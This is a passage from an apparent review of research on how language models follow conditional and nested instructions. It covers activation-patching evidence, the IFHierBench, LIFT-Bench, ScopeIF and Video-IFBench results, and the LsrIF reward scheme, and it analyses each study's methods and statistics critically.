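A different kind of experiment suggests that judging and picking are separate operations. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied three small open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The prompt gave a rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then eight examples and a new number.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Thavarasa and Sukumar ran one prompt, copied its activations at a single layer into the run of a second prompt, and checked whether the second prompt's answer changed. This method is called activation patching. In the cases shown below, the second prompt had a number above 5, so its answer without copying was "dog". They also ran the reverse cases, in which the second prompt's number was 5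 or less.

The first prompt sometimes had a swapped rule, with "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" for the rest. This makes it possible to tell whether a layer carries the verdict on the condition or the word to be printed. For Gemma-3-4B in English, the results were almost always as follows:

| Rule in the first prompt | Its number | Its own answer | Second prompt's answer after copying layer 22 | After copying layer 23 |
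|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 or less | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped | above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped | 5 or less | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, each prompt produces "dog" on its own, but copying the activations at layer 22 produces "cat". Those activations must have carried the result "not greater than 5", which the second prompt's rule then turned into "cat". At layer 23, the activations carried the answer instead.

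The researchers found a similar layer for the verdict in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, and the other narrowly missed their threshold. They found no equally general mechanism for picking the answer. An intervention that switched "dog" and "cat" had no effect on "fox" and "owl", so the step from verdict to answer seems to depend on the particular words.

If the two operations are separate, a model could evaluate a condition correctly and still pick the wrong branch. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly. Applying the method to failed responses would be more informative. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest comparing the verdict with what the model then does to detect mismatches. This requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most leading models.

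The models also answered between 92.6% and 100% of the prompts correctly, so a simple if-then rule isn't hard in itself, even for small models. But the task was about as easy as a conditional can be, with eight worked examples, a trivial condition and a one-word answer.

### Is it just misreading?

This high accuracy supports the more ordinary explanation that models follow if-then rules well but make errors because they misread the input. On this view, conditional instructions only make it possible to see mistakes that would go unnoticed with a plain list.

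ComplexBench's results are compatible with this view, because models that took the right branch seemed to meet its constraints about as often as they met constraints in a plain list. AgentIF's experiment doesn't settle the question, since removing the "if" would prevent both misreading the input and mishandling the rule. KCIF's results are harder to explain as misreading. Rules about numbers lowered accuracy even on answers like "none of these", which a model is unlikely to mistake for a number. But the drop may come from general distraction, which any irrelevant sentence could cause.

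A tester could separate the two explanations by asking about the condition directly. The tester would give the model the full prompt about the lamp twice, once with the request to write the reply and once with that request replaced by the question "Is this complaint about delivery?" Suppose the reply follows the wrong branch for 20 of 100 reviews, and the model answers the question wrongly for 8 of those 20. Misreading could explain those 8 replies, but the other 12 would need a different explanation.

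The separation isn't perfect, because a direct question draws attention to the condition. Some of the 12 may be reviews that the model reads correctly when asked about them directly but misread while writing its response. A prompt that states the verdict, like the "condition given" version of the matched comparison, would avoid this problem, because any remaining wrong branches could not come from misreading the review.

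### Testing whether inactive branches interfere

Wen and colleagues suspect that inactive branches interfere with the right one, but they didn't test this. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, scores on Selection rose when people broke the instructions down. That is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it, because breaking the instructions down changed other things besides the inactive branches.

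About a quarter of the instructions in AgentIF contain rules about other rules. Among these rules, models generally did worst on the ones that tell them to follow only one particular constraint. Qi and colleagues suggest that such a rule may conflict with the original constraints and confuse the model. That would be a kind of interference, but they offer it only as a possible explanation.

A direct test would keep the review, the condition and the active branch the same, and change only the branch that doesn't apply. Every version would state that the complaint is about delivery, so that a misread review couldn't affect the result:

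| Inactive branch | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| "Otherwise, sign it however you like" | Measures the cost of having a second branch at all |
| "Otherwise, sign it 'Support Team'" | Adds a competing signature |
| "Otherwise, sign it 'Support Team' and mention our Bristol office" | Adds a detail that is easy to trace |

If inactive branches interfere, fewer replies should end with "Delivery Team" as the alternative becomes more specific. Mentions of the Bristol office help to explain any drop, because a model would have almost no reason to mention Bristol without the last version's instruction. If a reply contains both "Support Team" and Bristol, the model has followed the wrong branch completely. If it contains "Delivery Team" and Bristol, the model has followed the right branch but included part of the other one.

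The tester could then increase the number of inactive branches from one to five, padding the shorter prompts with unrelated text, as in the matched comparison. If accuracy on the active branch fell as inactive branches replaced unrelated text, interference would be the likely cause.

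## Does deeper nesting cause failures of its own?

Most of the recent evidence on nesting concerns scope (constraints on parts of a response) rather than if-thens inside other if-thens. When constraints apply to parts of the response, GPT-5.5 does much worse in one 2026 benchmark, IFHierBench, but much better in another, LIFT-Bench.

### Prompts at four depths

Mao and Chen generated the 600 prompts of IFHierBench automatically, with 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, all constraints apply to the whole response, as in a request for an all-lowercase poem about a cat. At depth 3, a constraint may apply to one item of a list in a field nested inside another field. In one example, the model must write a riddle as a JSON object with a "target_audience" field. That field must contain a "Sources" field with exactly three different items, one of them in lowercase.

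Each prompt began as an IFEval task. GPT-5.4 removed the original constraints, listed words related to the topic, and picked formats that suited the task. A program then built a tree of constraints from the top down. It chose a format for the response, such as JSON or Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists), then the response's parts, then constraints on each part. It had 35 kinds of constraint to choose from, 10 on structure and 25 on content. It rejected incompatible pairs, such as all capitals with all lowercase, and combinations of length limits that no text could meet. It then used templates to turn the tree into sentences. Mao and Chen acknowledge that the templates make the prompts more uniform than natural ones. Some prompts, like the riddle with three sources, are also unrealistic requests.

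Suppose the reply about the late lamp must be JSON, with a "reply" field that contains an "opening" and a "body". If the checker can't find a part, it fails everything inside that part. A model that names the outer field "response" therefore also fails every constraint on the opening and the body, however good the text is. A container also fails if anything inside it fails. Both rules can lower the per-constraint rate, but neither affects the all-pass rate, because one failure is enough to fail a prompt.

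### Results by depth

Mao and Chen tested seven models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 set to a high level of thinking. The table shows percentages, and all columns except the last are all-pass rates:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All depths | Per-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 53.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
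| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 33.2 | 24.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 15.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 48.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 33.0 |

Every model lost between 37 and 53 points at the first level of nesting. Mao and Chen suggest that models mostly see flat constraints in training. For the four weakest models, the score over all depths says little about nesting, because most of it comes from the flat prompts. Kimi-K2.5 would have scored 13.0% overall if it had failed every nested prompt. (Qwen and Gemma ran in a compressed form on a single graphics card, which may have lowered their scores.)

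Mao and Chen describe two main patterns of failure. DeepSeek-R1, Gemma, Kimi and Qwen usually met some constraints but rarely all of them. Gemini-3-Flash tended to lose a whole structure at once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fall between these patterns, meeting individual constraints only moderately more often than they met all of them together.

### Deeper prompts have more constraints

The fall from depth 0 to depth 3 would be good evidence that nesting itself causes failures if the prompts at each depth had the same number of constraints. Mao and Chen don't report the number of constraints at each depth, but their results allow an estimate.

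The overall per-constraint rate is an average of the rates at the four depths, weighted by the number of constraints at each. If depths 0 to 3 contain about 7%, 20%, 30% and 43% of the constraints, the weighted averages match the published totals for all seven models to within 0.2 points. Each depth has 150 prompts, so a prompt at depth 3 must have about six times as many constraints as one at depth 0.

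Claude's results also give a minimum for the average number of constraints in a flat prompt. Claude failed 21.3% of the flat prompts, and each failed prompt has at least one failed constraint, so there were at least 21.3 failed constraints per 100 prompts. Claude failed 7.0% of all constraints in these prompts, so 100 flat prompts contain at least 304 constraints, or about three each. Prompts at depths 1, 2 and 3 must then average at least about 9, 13 and 18 constraints.

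These minimums give a rough stacking baseline. The table assumes that failures are independent and that models meet nested constraints as often as flat ones, which is 95.2% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 93.0% for Claude:

| Depth | Constraints per prompt | GPT-5.5, expected | GPT-5.5, observed | Claude, expected | Claude, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 86.7% | 80% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 9 | 64% | 49.3% | 52% | 42.0% |
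| 2 | 13 | 53% | 43.3% | 39% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 18 | 41% | 35.3% | 27% | 22.7% |

The number of constraints could therefore account for most of the drop. The rest is about 10 to 15 points at depth 1 and doesn't grow with depth. At depth 3 it is only 4 to 6 points. The baseline could be too high, because there may be more constraints than assumed, or too low, because failures on plain lists tend to cluster.

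The per-constraint rates show the same pattern. GPT-5.5's rate was 95.2% at depth 0, then 59.8%, 59.7% and 66.9% as depth increased. Claude's was 93.0%, then 60.3%, 56.7% and 61.1%. Both models did worse once a response had to have parts, and adding more layers made no clear difference. But Gemini-3-Flash's rate kept falling, from 80.4% to 43.9%, 20.5% and 7.9%.

The numbers of constraints also explain why Gemini's overall per-constraint rate is below its all-pass rate, even though its per-constraint rate is higher at each depth. Gemini does well on flat prompts, which are a quarter of the prompts but only about 7% of the constraints, so they raise the overall all-pass rate more than the overall per-constraint rate.

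### Losing everything at once

At depth 1, GPT-5.5 met 59.8% of constraints overall and met every constraint in 49.3% of prompts. These rates are much too close for the failures to be independent. If they were, GPT-5.5 would have met every constraint in about 36% of prompts with two constraints each, or 1% with nine. If all the prompts had the same number of constraints, the responses that failed would have met only about a fifth of their constraints on average.

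The rule that fails everything inside a missing container could produce this pattern. Suppose a share f of responses lose every constraint because the checker can't find the outermost container, and the rest meet each of their n constraints with probability p. Then

per-constraint rate = (1 − f) × p, and

all-pass rate = (1 − f) × pⁿ.

For GPT-5.5, the estimates are f = 39% and p = 98% at depth 1, with nine constraints, and f = 31% and p = 96% at depth 3, with 18 constraints. For Claude, they are f = 37% and p = 96% at depth 1, and f = 35% and p = 94% at depth 3. This division is approximate because real responses can also lose a single section. But it suggests that both models follow nested constraints about as reliably as flat ones when the checker finds the containers.

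Mao and Chen's results for different kinds of constraint support the same conclusion. The five hardest kinds were character limits, word limits, sentence limits, a required first word for a given paragraph, and a choice from a fixed set of values. GPT-5.5 met these between 82% and 98% of the time, and Gemini between 78% and 86%. Yet GPT-5.5's overall rate was 65.3% and Gemini's was 24.1%. The figures for each kind presumably exclude constraints that failed only because their container was missing.

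The subtree rule probably explains why the per-constraint rate drops so sharply and why failures cluster. It doesn't affect the all-pass rate, so it can't explain why that rate is lower.

It is less clear why the containers go missing. A model may leave out a required heading or field. Some prompts also ask for Markdown headings inside a JSON field, where a line break typed directly into the text makes the whole object invalid. Those failures are real, since other software would also reject the response. However, the paper's sample code passes the response to a JSON parser unchanged, so a correct object would fail if the model put an introductory sentence before it or wrapped it in the code-block marks that chat models often add. Mao and Chen don't say whether the full checker removes such wrapping. This matters most for Gemini-3-Flash because, by the calculation above, about 92% of its depth-3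 responses received no credit for any constraint, while the rest met 98% of their constraints.

### The order of constraints in reasoning traces

Mao and Chen also looked at how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about the 150 depth-3 prompts before answering. A model could work through the constraint tree depth-first, finishing everything about one section before starting the next, or breadth-first, settling all the sections before any of their contents.

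Claude usually began its reasoning by copying out the constraints as a numbered list, so the researchers removed that list. For each constraint, they chose a distinctive phrase, such as a keyword or a field name, and recorded where it first appeared in the remaining reasoning. They then checked which of the two orders fitted the sequence better. Depth-first fitted better on 67% of prompts for Claude and 62% for GPT-5.5. A random order would give about half, and with 150 prompts neither result is likely to be due to chance.

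But the prompts seem to list constraints depth-first. In the riddle example, the lowercase rule for one item comes before the higher-level rules that the list must have three items and no duplicates. A model that read the prompt from top to bottom would show the same preference. To test for planning, the researchers would need to shuffle the constraints, or list them level by level, and see whether the reasoning still went branch by branch.

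Mao and Chen write that the two models cope with depth 3 "precisely because" they reason explicitly about the tree. They didn't compare the reasoning traces of successful and failed responses or run the models with reasoning turned off. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, but it passed only 2.7% of the depth-3 prompts. Elsewhere, they attribute the two models' lead to size and training data, which they didn't test either.

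### The opposite result in LIFT-Bench

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) compares constraints on sections with constraints on a whole document. Each of the 784 tasks in its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document on a topic from Wikipedia. In the sectioned tasks, the prompt gives an outline with separate constraints listed under each section's name. For example, a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the global tasks, the prompt has no outline and every constraint applies to the whole document.

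Programs check constraints on language, capital letters, emoji and the number of times a word appears. Google's Gemma-4-31B judges whether the text covers the required content and whether its tables, lists and code meet the requirements. The score for a task is the average over its constraints. If the task has an outline, following it makes up 10% of the score. Each model attempted every task eight times.

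Of the 17 models, 16 scored higher on the sectioned tasks:

| Model | Sectioned tasks | Global tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The sectioned tasks have up to 80 constraints in one prompt, while the global ones have at most ten. A large total does little harm to strong models when the constraints belong to different sections. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more to the rest of the document in up to three steps. Each step lowered the section's score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 nano lost 5.5% per step, which helps explain why it was the one exception.

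Goldstein and colleagues also compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, to check whether the number of constraints could explain the low global scores. Every model in that comparison except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the global tasks, so something other than the total number of constraints makes those tasks harder.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

IFHierBench varies nesting depth, but LIFT-Bench's outlines all have the same maximum depth, and its constraints apply to the lowest sections. The conflict therefore concerns only the step from constraints on the whole response to constraints on its parts, where IFHierBench shows its largest drop.

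Scoring explains some of the difference, because LIFT-Bench averages over constraints and IFHierBench's main score is the all-pass rate. Suppose a global task has 4 constraints and a sectioned one has 30. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5's averages of 0.71 on global tasks and 0.96 on sectioned ones would correspond to all-pass rates of about 25% and 29%. All-pass scoring could therefore remove most of the gap in LIFT-Bench, but sectioned tasks would still score slightly higher. Averaging would still show a drop on the nested prompts in IFHierBench, because GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate fell there too.

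The sectioned and global prompts in LIFT-Bench also differ in layout. The sectioned prompts list constraints as bullet points under each section's name, while the global prompts put them in a paragraph. A model may follow a rule in a list but miss it in a paragraph. Goldstein and colleagues wrote code that puts the global constraints in a bulleted list, but they didn't use it for the released tasks. Testing the same constraints in both layouts would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

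Another likely cause is crowding, where many constraints apply to the same text. Nine constraints on one document form 36 pairs that could conflict, while three constraints on each of three sections form only nine. IFHierBench's generator rejects incompatible constraints, but LIFT-Bench's pipeline doesn't check a task's constraints against one another. A task could, for example, require both a document entirely in capitals and working Python code. Goldstein and colleagues matched the total number of constraints, but that doesn't equalize the number that apply to the same text.

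GPT-5 nano is much weaker than GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the sectioned tasks, but on the global tasks it did as well as GPT-5.5 and better than the other two. The global tasks may therefore partly measure how a model happens to deal with awkward or contradictory requests.

A global constraint can also be harder because it covers more text. Writing one section in German is easier than writing the whole document in German, and a limit on how often a word may appear is easier to break in a long text. The released global tasks came from a separate run of the generator, so they differ from the sectioned tasks in their constraints as well as their scope.

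The judge probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups of tasks mix judged constraints with ones that programs check. But it does make the scores less precise. In a sample of 305 judgements, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 texts that people had rejected, and it accepted 68 of them when it was given the full prompt and the whole document instead of the relevant passage. In a global task, the relevant passage is the whole response, so lenient judging would, if anything, raise the global scores.

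The most important difference may be how the prompts describe the required structure. LIFT-Bench gives models a complete Markdown outline to copy, and the leading models followed it almost perfectly. IFHierBench describes the structure one sentence at a time, and may put a list inside JSON or Markdown inside a field. If about a third of GPT-5.5's nested responses on IFHierBench lose their outer container, the difficult part seems to be assembling that container, or at least assembling one that the checker accepts. LIFT-Bench largely removes that difficulty, so its high scores don't contradict IFHierBench's low ones.

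### Evidence without a subtree rule

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026; Wen also led the work on ComplexBench) provides a third comparison, with a more flexible checker. Its test set has 1,000 instructions and sorts constraints by the text they govern: the whole response, every unit of some kind (each paragraph), a position (the first sentence), or units that satisfy a condition (sentences that contain "however"). Nested scopes combine these, as in "the final sentence of every paragraph".

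After seeing the response, a judge model can write a short program to count words or extract passages, so unexpected formatting doesn't automatically cause a failure. On a sample of 5,350 constraints, its verdicts agreed with people's 93.5% of the time.

The table gives per-constraint rates, in percent. The middle column is the plain average of the rates for the three single-layer scopes:

| Model | Whole response | One layer | Nested |
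|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 75.1 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 39.8 | 32.7 |

Wen, Niu and colleagues conclude that difficulty grows with the complexity of the scope. That fits the small Qwen model, which lost 14 points at the first step and another seven on nested scopes. The larger models lost between 10 and 17 points at the first step but less than three more on nested scopes, where Seed-2.0-Pro lost nothing. These larger models follow the same pattern as GPT-5.5 and Claude in IFHierBench, but on a smaller scale and without the subtree rule. Their results make it more credible that the first layer causes a modest drop in performance, and less credible that each additional layer causes a large one.

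Even the drop in performance at the first layer may come partly from stacking. A rule about every sentence is one constraint, but the model has to follow it many times. If it succeeds 95% of the time in each of eight sentences, it will follow the rule in all eight only 66% of the time. The different scopes may also involve different kinds of requirement, some harder than others.

The same models' scores on IFHierBench also show why the benchmark's per-constraint rate needs caution. Wen, Niu and colleagues report a per-constraint rate of 46.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, almost twice the 24.1% that Mao and Chen report for the newer Gemini-3-Flash. But Gemini-3-Flash has the higher all-pass rate, 33.2% to 20.8%. The two papers may have used different settings, but the per-constraint rates could also differ this much if one model loses a container often and the other only occasionally, even if both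 are equally good at following the constraints inside.

A tester could measure the effect of depth directly by wrapping the same task in extra layers. The prompt could ask for a summary of at most 20 words that contains "late" and has no commas, first as the whole response, then as the value of a JSON field, then with that field nested inside one or two others. The tester could score the three constraints twice, once with the strict checker and once after extracting the summary by hand. If only the strict score fell with depth, the extra layers would be making the format harder to produce without making the constraints harder to follow.

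### Logical nesting in current models

There is much less evidence about if-thens inside other if-thens. Wen and colleagues' ComplexBench scores by depth come mainly from 2024 models, and LogicIF's difficulty formula combines nesting with length. For newer models, the closest test is *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos. Some require the model to pick one of several branches based on what the video shows. Others arrange the conditions in a tree where exactly one path from top to bottom has only true conditions.

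The table shows the all-pass rate for both kinds, in percent. It also requires the response to carry out the task on the correct branch:

| Model | One set of branches | Tree of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.9 | 7.6 |

All five models did worse on trees, but some of the errors must come from misreading the video. Liu and colleagues often created a false condition by changing one detail of a true one, such as "keyboard" to "screen". GPT-5.4 also received only 50 frames per video because of an interface limit, while the Gemini models received one frame per second.

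Deeper trees were harder, but by less than the extra conditions might suggest. Gemini-3-Pro carried out the right task in 64.6% of trees with two to four levels and 55.6% of those with eight to fourteen, while Qwen3.5-397B fell from 40.5% to 22.2%. If every level required a separate judgement with a constant chance of success, doubling the depth would square the success rate. Gemini-3-Pro's 64.6% at four levels would then become 42% at eight, and Qwen3.5-397B's 40.5% would become 16%, with lower rates in deeper trees. A model may not need to judge every condition correctly if it can choose the path that fits the video best.

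Liu and colleagues also varied the number of inactive branches while keeping the correct branch the same. Gemini-3-Flash did the right task in 66.7% of cases with two branches and 56.5% with four. Qwen3.5-397B without thinking fell from 58.0% to 39.1%. The inactive branches may be interfering, but the drop could also arise because each added branch gives the model another condition to check against the video. The percentages are consistent with a set of 69 instructions, which would make Gemini's drop only about seven instructions.

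Moving the correct branch had a larger effect on some models. Qwen3.5-397B without thinking succeeded 70.6% of the time when the correct branch came first and 29.4% when it came third. With thinking, its success rate fell from 76.5% to 52.9%. Most of the other models also did best when the correct branch came first. Nested trees could therefore be hard partly because the correct path is often not the first one, which has nothing to do with depth.

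Two studies of text and code suggest that depth matters more than this. *LexInstructEval* (2025) separately varied the number of instructions in a prompt and how deeply each one was nested. For both OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a level of nesting usually lowered accuracy more than adding a shallow instruction did, and DeepSeek-R1 was much more sensitive to depth than o3. However, an extra level may add more work than an extra instruction, so the comparison depends on treating each as one unit.

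In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), models had to write code in an invented language after reading its grammar. One measure of correctness for the model MiMo-V2-Flash fell from 39.0% at depth 2 to 0.5% at depth 20. Else-branches made performance worse, and the model often failed to track which block it was in, leaving some unfinished and closing others too soon. This task required producing deeply nested text, so it is closer to IFHierBench's JSON than to following a customer-service rule with several conditions.

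A cleaner test of logical depth would state the facts in the prompt, for example that an order is late, cost £80 and came from a new customer. One version would present the rules as a nested tree, and the other as a flat list in which each rule includes all its conditions, such as "if the order is late and the customer is new". Both would require the same reply and contain the same active constraints. If models did worse on the tree, misreading the input or the number of constraints on the reply would be unlikely to explain the difference.

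## What do reasoning and training experiments show about how models read instructions?

A wrong reply rarely shows whether a model understood an if-then rule but made a mistake in following it, or never connected each branch with its condition. Researchers have looked for other evidence by training models on structured instructions, turning written reasoning on and off, and examining the models' internal calculations.

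### Two accounts of reading

On the checklist account, a model picks out phrases that look like requirements, such as "Thank you" and "under 40 words", and tries to satisfy them with little regard for the "if" and "otherwise" that connect them. On the structure account, it works out which requirements apply, and to which part of the response, and writes accordingly. The two accounts make different predictions about changes to the running example:

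| Change | Checklist account | Structure account |
|---|---|---|
| Praise replaces the complaint about the lamp | The reply keeps much the same mix of requirements | The reply opens with "Thank you" and stays under 40 words |
| The negative branch moves ahead of the positive one | The reply may change, because other phrases now come first | The reply stays the same |
| The words "positive" and "negative" trade places in the rules | The reply barely changes | The reply to the complaint opens with "Thank you" |
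| The model trains on structured instructions | Plain lists improve as much as structured instructions | Structured instructions improve more |

The checklist account is wrong in its pure form. Given worked examples, Thavarasa and Sukumar's small models could follow both the dog-or-cat rule and its reverse, which contains the same words. GPT-4 usually chose the right branch in ComplexBench.

But models don't always behave as the structure account predicts either. In Video-IFBench, most models did best when the correct branch came first, although branch order doesn't affect the logic.

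### How LsrIF rewards a response

Ren and colleagues trained models on structured instructions with LsrIF, a method they released in January 2026 and revised in May. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward for instruction following is usually an average over all the constraints, but LsrIF calculates it from the constraint tree.

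GPT-4.1 made the training prompts by adding one to five constraints to simple instructions and joining them in different ways. The data contain 17,510 parallel structures (And), 10,435 sequential ones (Chain) and 10,574 conditional ones (Selection). Programs check the constraints on format, length and keywords, and a small trained model judges the rest.

Each leaf of the tree scores 1 or 0. If a node has m children with rewards a₁ to a_m, its own reward depends on its type:

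- Parallel: the average, (a₁ + … + a_m) / m.
- Sequential: (g₁a₁ + … + g_m a_m) / m, where g_j is 0.5 raised to the number of earlier steps that were not fully correct.
- Conditional: the reward of the active branch alone. GPT-4.1 decides from the input which branch is active.

The same rules apply at every level, from the leaves up to the root.

In the paper's worked example, an instruction about a finance article has three steps in sequence, an if-then part, and a separate rule about commas. The response skips the first step, which is to output exactly "READY", but completes the other two. Skipping the first step halves the weight of the later two, so the sequence scores (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 3 = 0.33. The response scores 1 for meeting both constraints in the finance branch and 0 for breaking the comma rule. The final reward is the average of 0.33, 1 and 0, or 0.44.

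A constraint's weight depends strongly on its position in the tree. Adding "READY" would raise the reward to 0.67, while removing the commas would raise it to 0.78. The comma rule has more weight because it is on its own at the top level, where it counts as much as the three steps together.

Under the sequential rule, a failed step also lowers the credit for later steps that don't depend on it. In the running example, a summary of 22 words would halve the credit for the reply, even if the summary were accurate and the reply perfect.

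The conditional rule doesn't penalize a response for also following the inactive branch. One of the paper's prompts asks for a paragraph and a checklist. If the word "error" appears anywhere in the output, the checklist must be in lowercase; otherwise, the paragraph must begin with its core idea in bold. A response that does both satisfies either branch, so a model that treated the prompt as a flat list of requirements would earn full marks for this part. The condition also depends on the output, but LsrIF has GPT-4.1 judge conditions from the input, so the reward for such a prompt could be based on the wrong branch.

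### What the training improved

All six models that Ren and colleagues trained improved on ComplexBench, by between 0.3 and 6.5 points. The table gives scores in percent:

| Model | ComplexBench, before → after | IFEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.9 → 52.4 | 43.6 → 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.1 → 70.0 | 73.9 → 79.7 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.2 → 61.1 | 61.7 → 71.5 |
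| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.6 → 63.9 | 73.8 → 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 → 79.2 | 87.8 → 90.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.7 → 75.5 | 74.9 → 82.1 |

Every model gained more on IFEval, which contains only plain lists. The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, because the IFEval score is an all-pass rate and the training used many of the same kinds of constraint as IFEval. But much of the improvement evidently came from meeting individual constraints more reliably, which is not evidence of how a model reads the connections between them.

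The researchers also trained versions of Distill-Qwen-7B with parts of the method removed. They tested these on IFEval, on CFBench (another test of constraint following) and on arithmetic puzzles:

| Version | IFEval | CFBench | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Full LsrIF | 71.5 | 47.0 | 14.3 |
| Plain lists instead of structured data | 69.1 | 45.0 | 7.7 |
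| Structured data, but a plain average as the reward | 67.6 | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| No penalty on later steps | 68.7 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Inactive branches count too | 67.9 | 44.0 | 11.3 |

Training on plain lists produced 7.4 of the 9.8 points gained on IFEval, and the remaining 2.4 points amount to 13 of its 541 prompts. The plain-list version also put five constraints in every prompt and used the plain average as its reward, so the two versions differ in three ways. Structured data made a larger difference on the arithmetic puzzles, so it may improve step-by-step reasoning in general.

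These comparisons leave out ComplexBench, the only benchmark in the study built to test different structures. IFEval has no if-then instructions, so a lower IFEval score can't mean that a model has become worse at reading them. A more likely explanation is that counting inactive branches in the reward penalizes correct responses, which makes training less effective for every kind of prompt.

The penalty on later steps had a similarly puzzling effect, because it raised scores on IFEval, which has no sequences either. Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.7% with the penalty but only 75.0% without it, barely above its starting score of 73.9%. The penalty may help because it brings the reward closer to all-or-nothing. With the penalty, a response that fails the first of three steps earns 0.33 instead of 0.67, which pushes the model towards getting everything right, as an all-pass rate requires.

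Results by composition type would be a better test of the two accounts. Ren and colleagues give them only for Selection with Chain, and only for two models:

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.7 → 44.3 | 40.0 → 45.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.1 → 68.7 | 54.7 → 69.1 |

ComplexBench has about 470 scoring questions on Selection with Chain instructions and about 4,800 on the rest, enough to measure the gains on each group separately. The 14B model gained about 12 points on Selection with Chain and about two on everything else, as the structure account predicts. The 7B model gained about five points on Selection with Chain and about six on everything else, which fits the checklist account better.

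The 14B model's result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the training improved how a model handles structure, but it rests on one model and 85 instructions, in which choosing one branch can decide several questions. Ren and colleagues also tested their models on AgentIF, which can score conditional constraints separately, but they report only overall scores.

### Words that gained weight

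Ren and colleagues also examined which words in a prompt had the most influence on a model before and after training. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let E_i,d be the d-th number in the embedding of token i, and let L be the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the response. The saliency of the token is

S_i = |Σ_d (∂L/∂E_i,d) × E_i,d|.

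A token's saliency roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the token's whole embedding became slightly larger or smaller. The researchers subtracted each token's saliency before training from its saliency after training.

In the prompt about the paragraph and the checklist, saliency rose for "First", "then" and "else", and also for "bullet", "lowercase" and "bolded". In a logic puzzle, it rose most for "or" and "and". The researchers suggest that training led the models to give more importance to words that express the logic of an instruction.

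The paper supports this with a few examples, showing the instruction prompt for three models and the puzzle for one. It gives no average over many prompts, so readers can't tell whether connecting words generally gained more than other words.

The result would be ambiguous even if it held for thousands of prompts. A model that treats the instruction as a checklist would also need the words "bullet", "lowercase" and "bolded". It could use "then" and "else" to find where one requirement ends and the next begins, without working out what either word means for the response. It would be useful to compare the version of the model trained on plain lists. If "else" gained as much weight in that version, the structured data can't be the reason for the gain.

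Saliency also measures the effect of a tiny change in an embedding rather than a change in the instruction's logic. Deleting "else" or swapping the two conditions would test the effect of the logic directly. A model that read the structure would change its response correctly, but a high saliency score doesn't guarantee that a model would do so.

The researchers link the saliency results to changes in the models' attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens. They found that training changed the attention weights more in some layers than in others. This shows where training altered the model, but not that the altered weights connect a condition to its branch.

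### Reasoning that only repeats the instruction

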